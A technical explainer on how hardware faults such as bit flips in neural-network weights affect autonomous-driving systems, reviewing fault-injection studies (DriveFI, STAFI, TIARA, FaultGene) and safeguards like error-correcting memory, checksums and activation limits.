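End-to-end driving models also need a different measure of failure, because they may output a path instead of boxes. Testers can compare the path output under a fault with the fault-free path, as long as they account for the road. A path 30 centimetres off may be harmless in a wide lane but not beside a parked lorry. Zhao and colleagues therefore connected openpilot's network to a driving simulator and recorded whether the car left its lane or hit something.

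## When a perception error becomes a crash

Most perception errors that hardware faults cause don't lead to a crash, because the car usually detects the object correctly a moment later and still has room to brake. In published simulator tests, random faults led to a crash in 0% to about 6% of runs, but two carefully chosen bit flips in the weights of openpilot's network led to a crash in 85.5% of runs. An approval authority can use such tests to find dangerous faults and see how quickly they endanger the car, but the tests don't measure how often a real car would crash.

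### Why most errors do no harm

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. With comfortable braking, at 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres to stop, so it has 16 metres to spare. At 20 frames a second, a fault that hides the pedestrian for one frame uses up 0.7 of those metres. Comfortable braking would no longer be enough if the car missed the pedestrian in 23 frames in a row, or just over a second. With hard braking, at 8 m/s², it could still stop in time after missing the pedestrian for two seconds.

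Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this spare distance the safety potential:

safety potential = distance to the nearest obstacle − stopping distance.

They calculate it ahead and sideways, and they count the edge of the lane as an obstacle. The car is safe as long as both values are positive.

Jha and colleagues also explain why random faults rarely use up this distance. The driving systems they tested recalculated their outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct value soon replaced a wrong one. The software combined several sensors and tracked objects over time, and its controller smoothed out sudden commands. Many scenes also had nothing nearby for the car to hit.

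These protections work best against brief errors. A flipped bit in one of the vision model's weights can hide the same pedestrian in every frame, and the tracker eventually drops the pedestrian too. Another sensor can still help if it detects the pedestrian and the software gives it priority over the camera.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much different errors matter. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street between five approaching cars, and they falsified the information that reached its planner. In 8,695 normal runs, the car crashed about 1% of the time. In another 9,661 runs, they switched on one of six types of error:

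| Error | Odds of a collision compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| An approaching car is missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 times |
| Cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
| A car appears that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| All information arrives 0.58 seconds late | 3.0 times |
| All information arrives 0.29 seconds late | No significant change |
| Cars appear at the wrong distance | No significant change |

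The effect also depended on which approaching car the error involved. Hiding or inventing the first car raised the odds of a crash about sixfold, but doing the same with the third car cut them to a quarter of normal.

Lasting errors were especially dangerous. In about half of the runs with error injection, the software injected an error either for the whole run or not at all. The chance of an error varied from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%. The odds of a collision in this group, including the runs without an error, were 3.9 times normal. If the runs without an error crashed at the normal rate, about one in five runs with a lasting error ended in a collision. This figure applies to one junction and a simplified controller, but it illustrates why persistent faults need separate treatment.

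### Hazards, accidents and time to hazard

A hazard is a state of the car that can lead to an accident if nothing changes. Studies of openpilot count two kinds:

- In a **following-distance hazard**, the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead, and the gap divided by the car's own speed has fallen below a set number of seconds.
- In a **lane-departure hazard**, the car has left its lane by more than a set distance, such as 0.1 metres, while travelling above a set speed.

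An accident is a collision with the vehicle ahead, a vehicle in the next lane or something at the roadside. The time to hazard is the time from when the fault occurs to when the hazard begins.

Hazards are more common than accidents, so testers can learn more from the same number of runs by counting hazards. But the number they count depends on the chosen limit. At 56 km/h, a two-second limit makes any gap under 31 metres hazardous if the car is closing in, while a one-second limit allows gaps down to 16 metres. Hazard rates are comparable only if the testers used the same limits.

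The time to hazard limits how long a safeguard can take to act. It corresponds to the fault-tolerant time interval in ISO 26262, so a manufacturer needs the shortest plausible value. If the average is four seconds but some faults cause a hazard within one, a safeguard designed for the average could be too slow for those faults.

### DriveFI: finding the dangerous moments

Jha and colleagues built a fault-injection tool called DriveFI and used it in simulators on two Level 4 driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. Over several weeks they injected 5,000 random faults, and none caused a hazard. In 7.35% of the injections the software crashed or hung. Another 1.93% of single-bit flips silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, but the car recovered every time.

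The team also listed 98,400 faults that would force a software module's output to an extreme or false value, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days, so the team trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the car's variables influence one another. For each scene, the network predicted how a fault would change the car's motion, and therefore its safety potential. In less than four hours, it picked out 561 faults as dangerous. In simulation, 460 of these caused hazards, all in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

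How dangerous a fault is depends on when it occurs. In one example, a car is accelerating on a motorway at about 120 km/h when another driver moves into its lane, cutting the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6, the car can no longer stop in time. It might well have recovered if the same fault had occurred while the safety potential was still 20 metres.

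The 5,000 random trials produced no hazards and the 561 targeted ones produced 460, partly because they involved different kinds of fault. If at least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults are hazardous, 5,000 random draws from the list should have included about 23 of them. The random trials therefore probably consisted mostly of bit flips inside the graphics processor, which seldom force a command to its extreme. By the 3/*n* rule, the lack of hazards suggests that fewer than 0.06% of such faults would cause one in the tested scenes. The trials provide little evidence about flipped weights, because Jha and colleagues assumed that error correction protects the memory.

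### Ranking the weights by importance

Later studies injected faults into the network's weights. *Pitfalls of Deep Neural Networks in Automotive Environments*, submitted to a 2023 conference, compared a Level 2 and a Level 4 system in simulation and found the Level 4 system more susceptible to faults.

In 2024, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, published figures for a similar comparison. They tested openpilot and Learning by Cheating (LBC), a Level 4 research system, in the driving simulator CARLA. Openpilot's network has 5.8 million weights, and each 32-bit weight contains 496 possible pairs of bits, so there are about 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits in one weight. To narrow the search, the team scored each weight by

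importance = (gradient × weight)²,

where the gradient measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in that weight. They then compared double flips in 1,000 random weights with double flips in the 50 and 500 most important ones.

| System and weights | Following-distance hazards | Lane-departure hazards | Accidents | Driver has to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, random | – | 5.9% | 5.9% | – |
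| LBC, top 50 | – | 14% | 14% | – |
| Openpilot, random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| Openpilot, top 50 | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Without a fault, neither system had a hazard or an accident. The LBC tests had no vehicle ahead, so lane departures were the only possible hazard, and every one ended in an accident.

Openpilot looks much safer, but it relied on a driver. After a random fault, it handed back control in more than a fifth of the runs, usually because its planner could not find a feasible path. A driverless car would have to stop itself in those cases, possibly while its perception network was still giving wrong results. Accident rates measured on openpilot therefore can't be applied directly to a driverless car. The comparison also doesn't show that Level 4 systems are inherently more fragile, because LBC had neither a driver nor safety checks.

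### STAFI: choosing both the bits and the moment

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues combined both kinds of targeting in a method called STAFI. They ran openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds and began with the car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 metres behind another vehicle. There were four scenarios:

- The car follows a curved lane.
- The vehicle ahead slows to 20 mph at a junction.
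- The vehicle ahead stops for an obstacle.
- A third vehicle cuts in.

The team looked for faults that caused one of five effects: unwanted acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with steering to either side. They repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 runs.

To choose the bits, they ranked the weights by the same importance score and kept the top 100. They then used recordings of real drives to test flipping the sign bit and other high-order bits in these weights. They kept the flip that moved the predicted path furthest in the unwanted direction, then searched for a second one. During the simulated drive, a monitor activated the flips at a dangerous moment, such as a gap of less than 2.5 seconds to a slower vehicle when the aim was unwanted acceleration.

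| Bits flipped | Timing | Following-distance hazards | Lane-departure hazards | Accidents | Time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | – |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 13.9 s |
| Random, in the top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 12.8 s |
| Targeted | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% | 6.5 s |
| Targeted | Targeted | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% | 3.6 s |

Choosing which bits to flip mattered far more than choosing when to flip them. This makes sense for a flipped weight, which will still be in memory when the next dangerous situation arises, so the timing mainly shortened the wait.

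Steering faults led to hazards fastest. When bit flips made the car steer right, it reached a hazard after 1.3 seconds, or about 20 metres of travel, and crashed in 87.5% of runs. When they caused only acceleration, the car reached a hazard after 4.7 seconds and crashed in 43.75% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights in 16 bits instead of 32. They used only the acceleration faults and only the curve and slowing-vehicle scenarios. Targeted flips caused following-distance hazards in 35% of runs, lane departures in 50% and collisions with the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. With 20 repeats per scenario, that is 11 collisions in 40 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 44%. The newer version is also vulnerable, but this test is too small and too different from the earlier one to show whether it is safer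 than the old version.

### How strong the STAFI evidence is

Zhao and colleagues report that their method found 29.56 times as many hazards as the best alternative. This figure is the sum of the method's two hazard rates, 42.25% and 76%, divided by the 4% rate for random flips in the top 20 weights. One of those four percentage points comes from hazards that also occur in runs without any fault.

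A bigger problem is that the comparison tests flipped only sign bits, which leaves the size of a weight unchanged. The targeted search could also flip exponent bits, which can make a weight enormous. The search's advantage therefore comes partly from flipping more damaging bits, not just from choosing the weights well. The random double flips by Schmedding and colleagues could hit any bit of a weight, and they caused more following-distance hazards (2% instead of 0.5%) as well as many driver takeovers. A fairer test would flip random exponent and sign bits in the same 100 weights.

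The result also depends on how the memory handles errors. Standard error correction repairs a single flipped bit in a memory word and detects two, but cannot repair two. A computer with this protection would therefore receive an alarm if both flips were in the same word, and the 85.5% assumes that it does not respond effectively. However, the search picks the two bits one after the other, and nothing in the published method keeps them in the same word. If they were in different words, standard error correction would repair both.

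The random trials set only a loose limit on the probability of a crash. None of the 400 runs had an accident, so if all the runs were independent, that probability is below about 0.75% at 95% confidence for sign-bit flips in these four scenarios. But the 20 repeats were meant to capture random variation in the simulator, so they may have reused the same faults. If the runs contained only 20 different faults and each fault always had the same outcome, the limit would be about 14%. Schmedding and colleagues found signs that outcomes do repeat, as three of four corrupted LBC networks crashed in every run.

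Even the limit of 0.75% may be too high for a safety case. To keep crashes below 10 FIT, unhandled faults of this kind would have to occur at less than about 1,300 FIT, or less than about 170 FIT if 5.9% of them caused a crash, as in the random LBC tests.

The targeted runs disprove any claim that openpilot's network can tolerate every pair of bit flips, but the 85.5% is not the probability that a random pair would cause a crash.

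### TIARA: from still pictures to a moving car

Testing every possible fault in a driving simulator takes too long. In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) therefore present TIARA, a method that divides the work into two stages. They applied it to a lane-centring assistant that uses YOLOP, a network that detects lanes, drivable road and other vehicles.

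1. The team flipped the most significant bit of each of YOLOP's 7.94 million weights, one at a time, and ran the network on three still frames from each scenario. They measured how far each fault moved the estimated centre of the lane.
2. They took the 1,000 most damaging faults for each scenario and let the faulty network steer a car for 23 seconds in SCANeR, a commercial driving simulator.

The nine scenarios combined three situations (a straight road, a winding road and a vehicle changing lanes ahead) with daylight, night and rain. The first stage took about 6,600 hours of computing, and the second took 33. Simulating a drive with every fault would have taken at least 264,000 hours, or 30 years.

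Few of the selected faults pushed the car out of its lane: two in daylight, three at night and nine in rain. The steering controller corrected the rest. At night, with a vehicle changing lanes ahead, 70% of the faults raised the peak steering angle to more than 1.5 times normal, yet the car nearly always stayed in its lane. A test that checked the steering command but not the car's resulting path would have greatly overestimated the number of lane departures.

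Hegde and colleagues conclude that the controller masked between 99.1% and 99.8% of the faults they tested in the second stage. They calculate this by dividing the number of lane departures by 1,000 faults, but they tested 1,000 faults in each of three situations per weather condition. If the departure counts cover all three situations, the controller masked at least 99.7% of the faults.

Neither figure applies to bit flips in general, because the 1,000 faults were the worst of 7.94 million. If all the others were harmless, only about one flip in a million would push the car out of its lane. The team also tested 200 faults that had little effect in the first stage, and none caused a lane change. But 200 trials rule out only probabilities above about 1.5%, so the true share of flips that would push the car out of its lane remains very uncertain.

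In a 32-bit floating-point number, the most significant bit is the sign bit. If the team flipped that bit, they left out the exponent bits, which caused almost all the damage in the detector tests by Qutub and colleagues.

The car was also travelling at only 12 km/h in the lane-centring tests, and Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. In a separate test at 60 km/h, an emergency function had to steer the car back when it drifted towards the edge of its lane. Two of the high-impact faults prevented that correction.

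### FaultGene: a real computer on a simulated road

A simulation on a desktop computer may miss delays that occur on the car's own hardware. Yuan and Kurdahi therefore used their hardware-in-the-loop test bench, where a real embedded computer drives a simulated car. They injected bit flips into the computer's processor and graphics chip, and faults into the sensor data.

The effect of lost camera frames depended strongly on the manoeuvre. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules, these were the shares of runs that the car completed successfully:

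| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp curve | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

A manufacturer that tested only vehicle following would conclude that losing a tenth of the frames hardly matters.

When Yuan and Kurdahi flipped bits in processor registers, the flips did the most harm in the control module, less in planning and least in perception. Little software remains to correct a wrong steering command, while a wrong detection still has to pass through tracking and planning. These results are compatible with the STAFI results, because the program soon overwrites its registers, whereas a flipped weight affects one frame after another.

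FaultGene uses a language model to write the test scenarios. Its developers estimate that this cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. The manoeuvres ranked in much the same order in the generated tests as in the hand-written ones, but their success rates differed. For overtaking with 10% of frames lost, the success rate was 62.3% in the generated tests and 54.6% in the hand-written ones.

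Yuan and Kurdahi wanted to reproduce the trends rather than the exact rates. While developing the tool, they rejected scenarios in which the fault had no relevant effect on driving, and they could ask the model for a more severe fault. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but it makes the results unsuitable for estimating how often a fault causes a failure.

### From the simulator to a real car

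None of these studies compared its simulated faults with the same faults in a real car on a road or test track. Hegde and colleagues came closest, running YOLOP on an embedded computer and the steering controller on a separate machine, but they still simulated the camera, car and road. They repeated ten faults and saw two lane changes, the same number as in the pure simulation.

Even if the two set-ups agreed on all ten faults, their true disagreement rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The check also injected the same software change into the network on both set-ups, so it tested whether the embedded computer behaved like the desktop one, but not whether a changed weight resembles a real hardware fault.

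EU rules require manufacturers to show that simulated results correlate with physical ones. For fault tests, an authority could ask for separate evidence on each part of the simulation:

| Part of the simulation | What could be wrong | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | Real faults corrupt different or more values | Circuit-level injection or a beam test on the same chip |
| The camera images | The network finds computer graphics easier or harder than real scenes | Detection results for the same drive, recorded and simulated |
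| The computer | Delays and frame losses differ | Tests on the car's own computer |
| The car's motion | Tyres, brakes or steering respond differently | Track tests with the same commands |
| The traffic | Dangerous situations are too rare or too common | Records of how often each situation occurs on the road |

Fault-free runs are a good first check on the simulator. In the tests by Schmedding and colleagues, openpilot touched or crossed a lane line in 10% of these runs. If the real car does this less often, the network has less margin in the simulator than on the road, and fault tests may exaggerate the danger.

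Basic physics checks can expose other problems. Hegde and colleagues chose SCANeR partly because they consider CARLA's model of vehicle motion too simple. Yet they report a sideways acceleration of up to 13.9 m/s² in the lane-centring tests. A car turning in a circle with a five-metre radius at 12 km/h reaches only about 2.2 m/s², and ordinary tyres can rarely provide more than about 10 m/s² at any speed. The peak may be a brief numerical error with no effect on the lane-change counts, but an assessor should ask for an explanation.

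The injection software can also affect the results. In the junction tests by Nascimento and colleagues, the car's smallest distance from other vehicles averaged 8.62 metres in normal runs. In the group where each run had an error either throughout or not at all, the average was 1.73 metres smaller, but only about 18% of those runs contained an error. Even if the distance had fallen to zero in every one of them, the average would have dropped by only about 1.57 metres, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps the timing of the control software. The collision results look more reliable, because the odds of a collision didn't rise when errors were very rare. Testers can check for this problem by running the injection software without injecting any errors.

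The most direct evidence that the simulator is accurate would come from a test track. Engineers can load the corrupted weight they used in the simulator into a real car, then drive the car towards a soft dummy, with a safety driver and an independent brake on board. They should set the tolerance in advance, for example a difference of less than 20 centimetres between the real and simulated paths after one second. If they tested about 60 randomly chosen faults and found no disagreement, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the simulator is wrong about fewer than 5% of faults under those conditions.

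The sample should include plenty of faults that the simulator predicts to be harmless, because the manufacturer is likely to drop these from further testing even if the prediction is wrong. If the simulator wrongly predicts a crash, the manufacturer will probably investigate and find the mistake.

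## Safeguards and how to prove what they catch

No single safeguard catches every hardware fault that could make a car miss a pedestrian. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits but does not protect against faults in arithmetic circuits. Limiting a network's intermediate values prevented 97% of silent errors in one set of image classifiers and added about 0.5% more computation. The same method prevented only 64% in one steering network and had almost no effect in a test with 8-bit weights. A manufacturer therefore has to combine several safeguards, measure what they catch on its own chip and network, and show that the car reacts in time.

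### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When the computer reads the block, it repeats these counts, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit. The most common code corrects one flipped bit per block. Two flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the memory reports an error but cannot repair the data.

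*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that graphics processors typically use 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, which adds 6.25% to the memory. Sixteen check bits can form 65,536 patterns, and 272 of these indicate a single flipped bit. If many bits flip at once and produce a random pattern, there is a 0.4% chance that it matches one of those 272. The memory then changes one bit as if correcting a single flip, and gives no warning.

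In stacked memory, which places several chips on top of one another, a single driver circuit typically serves 32 bits, and Ko and colleagues warn that a defective driver can corrupt all of them. Conventional error-correcting codes detect nearly all such faults but can repair almost none. When a fault can't be repaired, a data centre can restart the job from a saved state, but a moving car needs an uncorrupted copy of the vision model's weights and enough time to load it.

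Error correction also misses mistakes that arise outside the memory. If a faulty multiplier produces a wrong result, the memory stores that result with valid check bits. Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024), in *Global Clipper*, point out that the multiply-and-add units in neural accelerators lack error correction.

### Lockstep processors and self-tests

A lockstep processor has two identical cores that run the same instructions, often a few clock cycles apart. A comparator checks their outputs and raises an alarm when they differ. This catches almost any random fault in one core within microseconds, so engineers don't have to predict which faults are harmless. Lockstep misses a wrong weight that both cores read from the same memory, and a stuck comparator can leave the pair unprotected. A second core is affordable for a small processor that supervises the brakes, but duplicating a large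 accelerator adds a lot to the car's price and power consumption.

Protecting only the most sensitive calculations takes fewer resources than protecting all of them. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an accelerator for satellites, describes earlier methods that rank a network's neurons by how well the network tolerates faults in them. These methods then assign the most sensitive neurons to protected circuits. The ranking may change whenever engineers retrain the network.

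In a periodic self-test, the chip feeds stored patterns through its circuits and compares the results with known answers. The test finds permanent faults but not transient faults that have already gone. The circuit has to stop its normal work during the test, so many systems run the test when the car starts. If a circuit line gets stuck ten minutes into a robotaxi's ten-hour shift, a start-up test will not find it until the next day.

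The computer can check the network's stored weights repeatedly by recalculating their checksum and comparing it with one recorded at the factory. For a 100-megabyte network, one check per second means reading 100 megabytes per second, a small load for memory that delivers tens of gigabytes per second. The check finds flipped bits in the stored weights but not errors in the calculations that use them.

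### Checksums on matrix calculations

Perception networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a simple sum can check the result. Suppose the accelerator multiplies

A = [1 2; 3 4] by B = [5 6; 7 8], which gives C = [19 22; 43 50].

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these two sums by B gives 62 and 72, which must equal the column sums of C. If a fault changes the 50 in C to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the software can repeat the calculation. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check increases the number of multiplications by only about 0.1%.

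The check has three weaknesses. If a weight in A flips before the software adds up the columns, both sides of the comparison contain the same error, so the software should calculate the column sums in advance from fault-free weights. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, add that the checksums may sit in unprotected memory. Floating-point rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the software needs a tolerance, and errors smaller than that tolerance can go undetected.

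### Limits on activation values

In a healthy network, the activations (intermediate results) in each layer stay within a fairly stable range. Software can learn this range and cut off anything outside it, including the enormous values that a flipped exponent bit can produce. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, call their version of this method Ranger. It works as follows:

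1. Engineers run the network without faults on a sample of its training images and record the smallest and largest value in each activation layer. Chen and colleagues used 20% of the images. In one network they examined closely, the largest values had stopped rising well before that point.
2. A program inserts these limits after each activation layer. It applies the same limits to any pooling or reshaping step that follows, because a sound step of this kind cannot output a larger value than it receives.
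3. When the network is in use, the software replaces any value above the upper limit with that limit, and any value below the lower limit with the lower one.

The extra limits in step 2 matter when a fault occurs between activation layers. Suppose one activation layer has an upper limit of 10 and the next has a limit of 1,000. A fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If the next convolution passes this value on unchanged, the second limit reduces it only to 1,000, still 500 times the correct value. Applying the first layer's limit to the pooling step as well reduces it to 10.

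Chen and colleagues injected single bit flips into eight networks that used 32-bit fixed-point numbers. For the two steering networks, they counted an error if the steering angle changed by more than a threshold, and averaged the results over four thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees.

| Network | Silent errors without Ranger | Silent errors with Ranger | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% | 97% |
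| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% | 98% |
| Nvidia's Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% | 64% |

Dave did worse because it calculates the steering angle with an arctangent function, which can turn a small error into a large change of angle. Chen and colleagues retrained it to output degrees directly, which made it more accurate and easier to protect. Their main steering result, a fall from 23.76% to 2.49%, appears to use the retrained version, since 23.76% is exactly the average of that version's 22.54% and Comma.ai's 24.98%. An assessor who applied that result to the original Dave would overestimate the protection.

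Tighter limits catch more faults but also cut off some normal values. When the team set the limits for the retrained Dave to cover 99.9% of normal values instead of all of them, the silent error rate fell to 2.9%, but the average steering error without faults rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. This is probably a bad trade for a car, because hardware faults are rare and the loss of accuracy affects every journey.

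When the limits covered all the sampled values, none of the eight networks lost accuracy. Ranger increased the amount of arithmetic by 0.53% on average, and the measured running time rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, or 2.4%.

Chen and colleagues used only ten images per network and left out some important faults. They assumed that error correction protects the memory, and they injected no faults into the last layer, where limits do not help. For that layer, they suggested duplicating the calculations instead.

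They also compared Ranger with other safeguards:

| Safeguard | Silent errors prevented | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies that vote | 100% | 200% |
| Repeating only the most vulnerable calculations | about 60% | 30% |
| Watching for unusual values, then recalculating | 99.5% | 74% |
| Checksums on convolution layers | 30% | less than 8% |
| Ranger | 97% | 0.5% |

The table somewhat overstates Ranger's advantage over checksums. Ranger's 97% applies to the classifiers and excludes the last layer, while the 30% for checksums is an estimate that counts every fault outside the convolution layers as a miss.

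### A safety case built on activation limits

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this method into a structured safety argument. For each type of fault, they estimate the probability of a loss as

P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))].

The researchers multiply this by the severity of the outcome and add up the results to get the total risk. Their formula slightly overestimates the risk. If detection and mitigation each succeed 99% of the time, it gives a 2% chance of a loss after a failure, while multiplying the two success probabilities gives a 98.01% chance of avoiding a loss, which leaves a 1.99% chance of one. The researchers treat the failure rate as a fixed property of the hardware, so their evidence concerns detection, mitigation and severity.

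The team flipped single bits in three image classifiers that use 32-bit floating-point numbers (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet). They measured detection recall, the share of silent errors in which at least one activation left its normal range. Recall was about 99% or higher for every network, for faults in both weights and activations. The 99.7% recall for weight faults in ResNet-50 is based on about 1,800 silent errors. In roughly five of these, all activations stayed within their normal ranges.

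Precision, the share of alarms that accompanied a wrong answer, was only 82% for activation faults in VGG-16, so nearly one alarm in five was unnecessary. Unnecessary alarms are a serious problem if each one stops the car, but hardly matter if the software just corrects the value.

**Mitigation.** The team compared several ways of replacing an out-of-range value. With an upper limit of 10, three of them work like this:

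| Faulty value | Ranger | Clipper | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,026 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 10^30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Backflip works out which bit probably flipped. Only a flip of the highest exponent bit could have turned a normal value into 10^30. That bit is 0 only in numbers below 2, so Backflip assumes that the original value was small.

Clipper and Backflip worked best, reducing silent errors to about 1% or less even with ten faults at once. Ranger was much weaker against weight faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet. Chen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about replacing values with zero, which spoiled three of five test images in VGG-16. Five images are too few to settle the question, so a manufacturer should compare the methods on its own network.

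**Severity.** The team then tested a ResNet-50 that sorted traffic-camera pictures into 11 classes, such as pedestrian, bicycle, car and background. They counted a mistake as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a car. Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of the most common type of critical mistake caused by weight faults, and more than 91% of the most common types caused by activation faults.

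The argument depends on Geissler and colleagues' untested assumption that the car could use a fallback or repeat the calculation in time when a fault produced an infinity or an invalid number. With ten weight faults, such values appeared in more than a fifth of runs with VGG-16 and AlexNet, even with the limits in place. A carmaker that reuses the argument must supply separate evidence that its fallback works.

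### Errors that stay within the limits

A limit of 45 stops a fault that raises an activation to a million, but not one that changes 3 to 30. It also doesn't stop faults that shrink a value, because fault-free activations can be close to zero too. These errors seldom changed the answers of the classifiers above, but they may matter more in a network that calculates distances, where a moderate error can place a pedestrian several metres too far away.

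Faults near the end of a network are also hard to correct. Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger to LBC, a research driving system, and tested four corrupted versions of its network in simulation. Ranger cut the accident rate from 100% to zero for faults in layers 10 and 30. The rate stayed at 100% for a fault in layer 37 and fell only from 84.7% to 78.4% for one in layer 38. The value Ranger substitutes this close to the output can itself be wrong enough to steer the car off course.

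Limiting values to their normal range has almost nothing to cut off in networks that use 8-bit integers. Engineers usually choose the scale so that the largest normal value is close to the largest number the format can hold, so a corrupted value cannot go far beyond the normal range. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with 8-bit numbers but did not test it. Ma and Bloom did, and found almost no benefit over an unprotected network. Their networks predicted quantities such as house prices from tables of data, so the size of the effect may differ for camera images, but the explanation applies to both.

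### Newer methods

Transformers need limits in more places. Syed and colleagues found that limiting only the activation layers did not remove all the phantom objects that bit flips caused in DINO-DETR, a transformer that detects objects. Their Global Clipper also limits the linear layers inside the attention blocks. It reduced the share of faulty detections to nearly zero for activation faults and to less than about 3% for weight faults, so the abstract's claim of 0% fits only the activation faults. The researchers flipped only sign and exponent bits, so the result does not cover smaller errors.

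*RangeGuard* moves the limits into the memory's error correction. The memory controller divides all possible values into a few numbered ranges and uses the check bits to protect each value's range number instead of its individual bits. If a fault moves a value into another range, the controller restores the right range and substitutes a typical value from it. With the usual 16 check bits per block, the stronger version can handle up to 64 corrupted bits, but it ignores errors that stay within a range. For 8-bit values, it has only one or two bits to describe the range, so the repair is coarse. Ko and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and two language models, so a carmaker would still have to test it on an object detector.

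Schemes that replace each weight's lowest bit with a parity bit can detect only an odd number of flipped bits. In simulations by Ko and colleagues, one such scheme missed 25% of faults that flipped two neighbouring bits and 50% of faults that corrupted up to 16 bits.

In another approach, called Projection Healing, Ma and Bloom trained networks so that each row of weights approximately follows a smooth pattern built from at most 32 cosine waves. If a weight departs sharply from this pattern, the software replaces it with the value predicted from the other weights. Compared with unprotected networks, these networks could accumulate about twice as many flipped bits before the prediction error rose by 5%, while networks with conventional error correction could accumulate 1.6 times as many.

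However, error correction did better when damage was light, and even the lightest damage tested affected more than one bit in 10,000. A car should reload its weights long before damage reaches that level. Projection Healing may therefore suit a satellite without error-correcting memory better than a car that has it.

### Comparing frames and computers

A pedestrian cannot vanish in the 50 milliseconds between two frames, so software can flag sudden changes in the list of detected objects. This check needs little computation and works well against a fault that spoils one frame. A corrupted weight is harder to catch this way, because the output may jump once and then stay consistently wrong. Pedestrians also disappear from view behind parked vans, so a strict check would cause many false alarms.

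A second computer that runs the same network on the same images can catch a lasting error. Running the network twice on one chip is usually too slow. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 33 milliseconds per frame and a detector, YOLOv5, that takes 25.5, so two runs would take 51. A permanent fault could also corrupt both runs in the same way.

Comparing the outputs of two computers can reveal a fault but not which computer has it. For braking, the car can act cautiously by responding to any object that either computer reports. Steering has no equivalent rule, since swerving left may be as dangerous as swerving right. For steering, the car therefore needs a third computer to outvote the faulty one, or a self-test that quickly identifies it.

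### An independent channel that can stop the car

The last safeguard detects danger regardless of how the fault arose. For example, a small computer with its own radar and power supply could apply the brakes whenever the car is about to hit something. This can catch faults that every check inside the main computer has missed. However, it acts late, may fail to recognise a pedestrian beside a parked car, and cannot correct a wrong steering command by braking. It also requires an extra sensor and computer, and may stop the car unnecessarily.

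A rule-based monitor is cheaper because it can use the existing sensors. AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* describes a design in which fixed rules keep the behaviour of AI models within set limits. If the rules rely on the same object list as the planner, they cannot react to a pedestrian missing from that list.

Openpilot's built-in checks caught faults that left the planner without a feasible path, but often missed faults that produced a plausible wrong one. In tests by Schmedding and colleagues, the planner reported an error and handed control back in 19.8% of runs with flips in random weights, but in only 4% of runs with flips in the 50 most important weights, where hazards were far more common.

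### Measuring diagnostic coverage

To measure coverage, engineers inject faults with the safeguards switched off and note which ones are dangerous. They then repeat the dangerous ones with the safeguards on and count how many the car detects or controls in time. Finally, they weight each kind of fault by how often it occurs:

coverage = (*r*₁ × *c*₁ + *r*₂ × *c*₂ + …) / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …),

where *r* is the rate of dangerous faults of one kind and *c* is the share of them that the safeguards catch. Here is an invented example:

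| Dangerous faults | Rate | Share caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits in memory | 300 FIT | 99.9% | 0.3 FIT |
| Faults in multipliers | 60 FIT | 97% | 1.8 FIT |
| Faults in control circuits | 40 FIT | 70% | 12 FIT |
| All | 400 FIT | 96.5% | 14.1 FIT |

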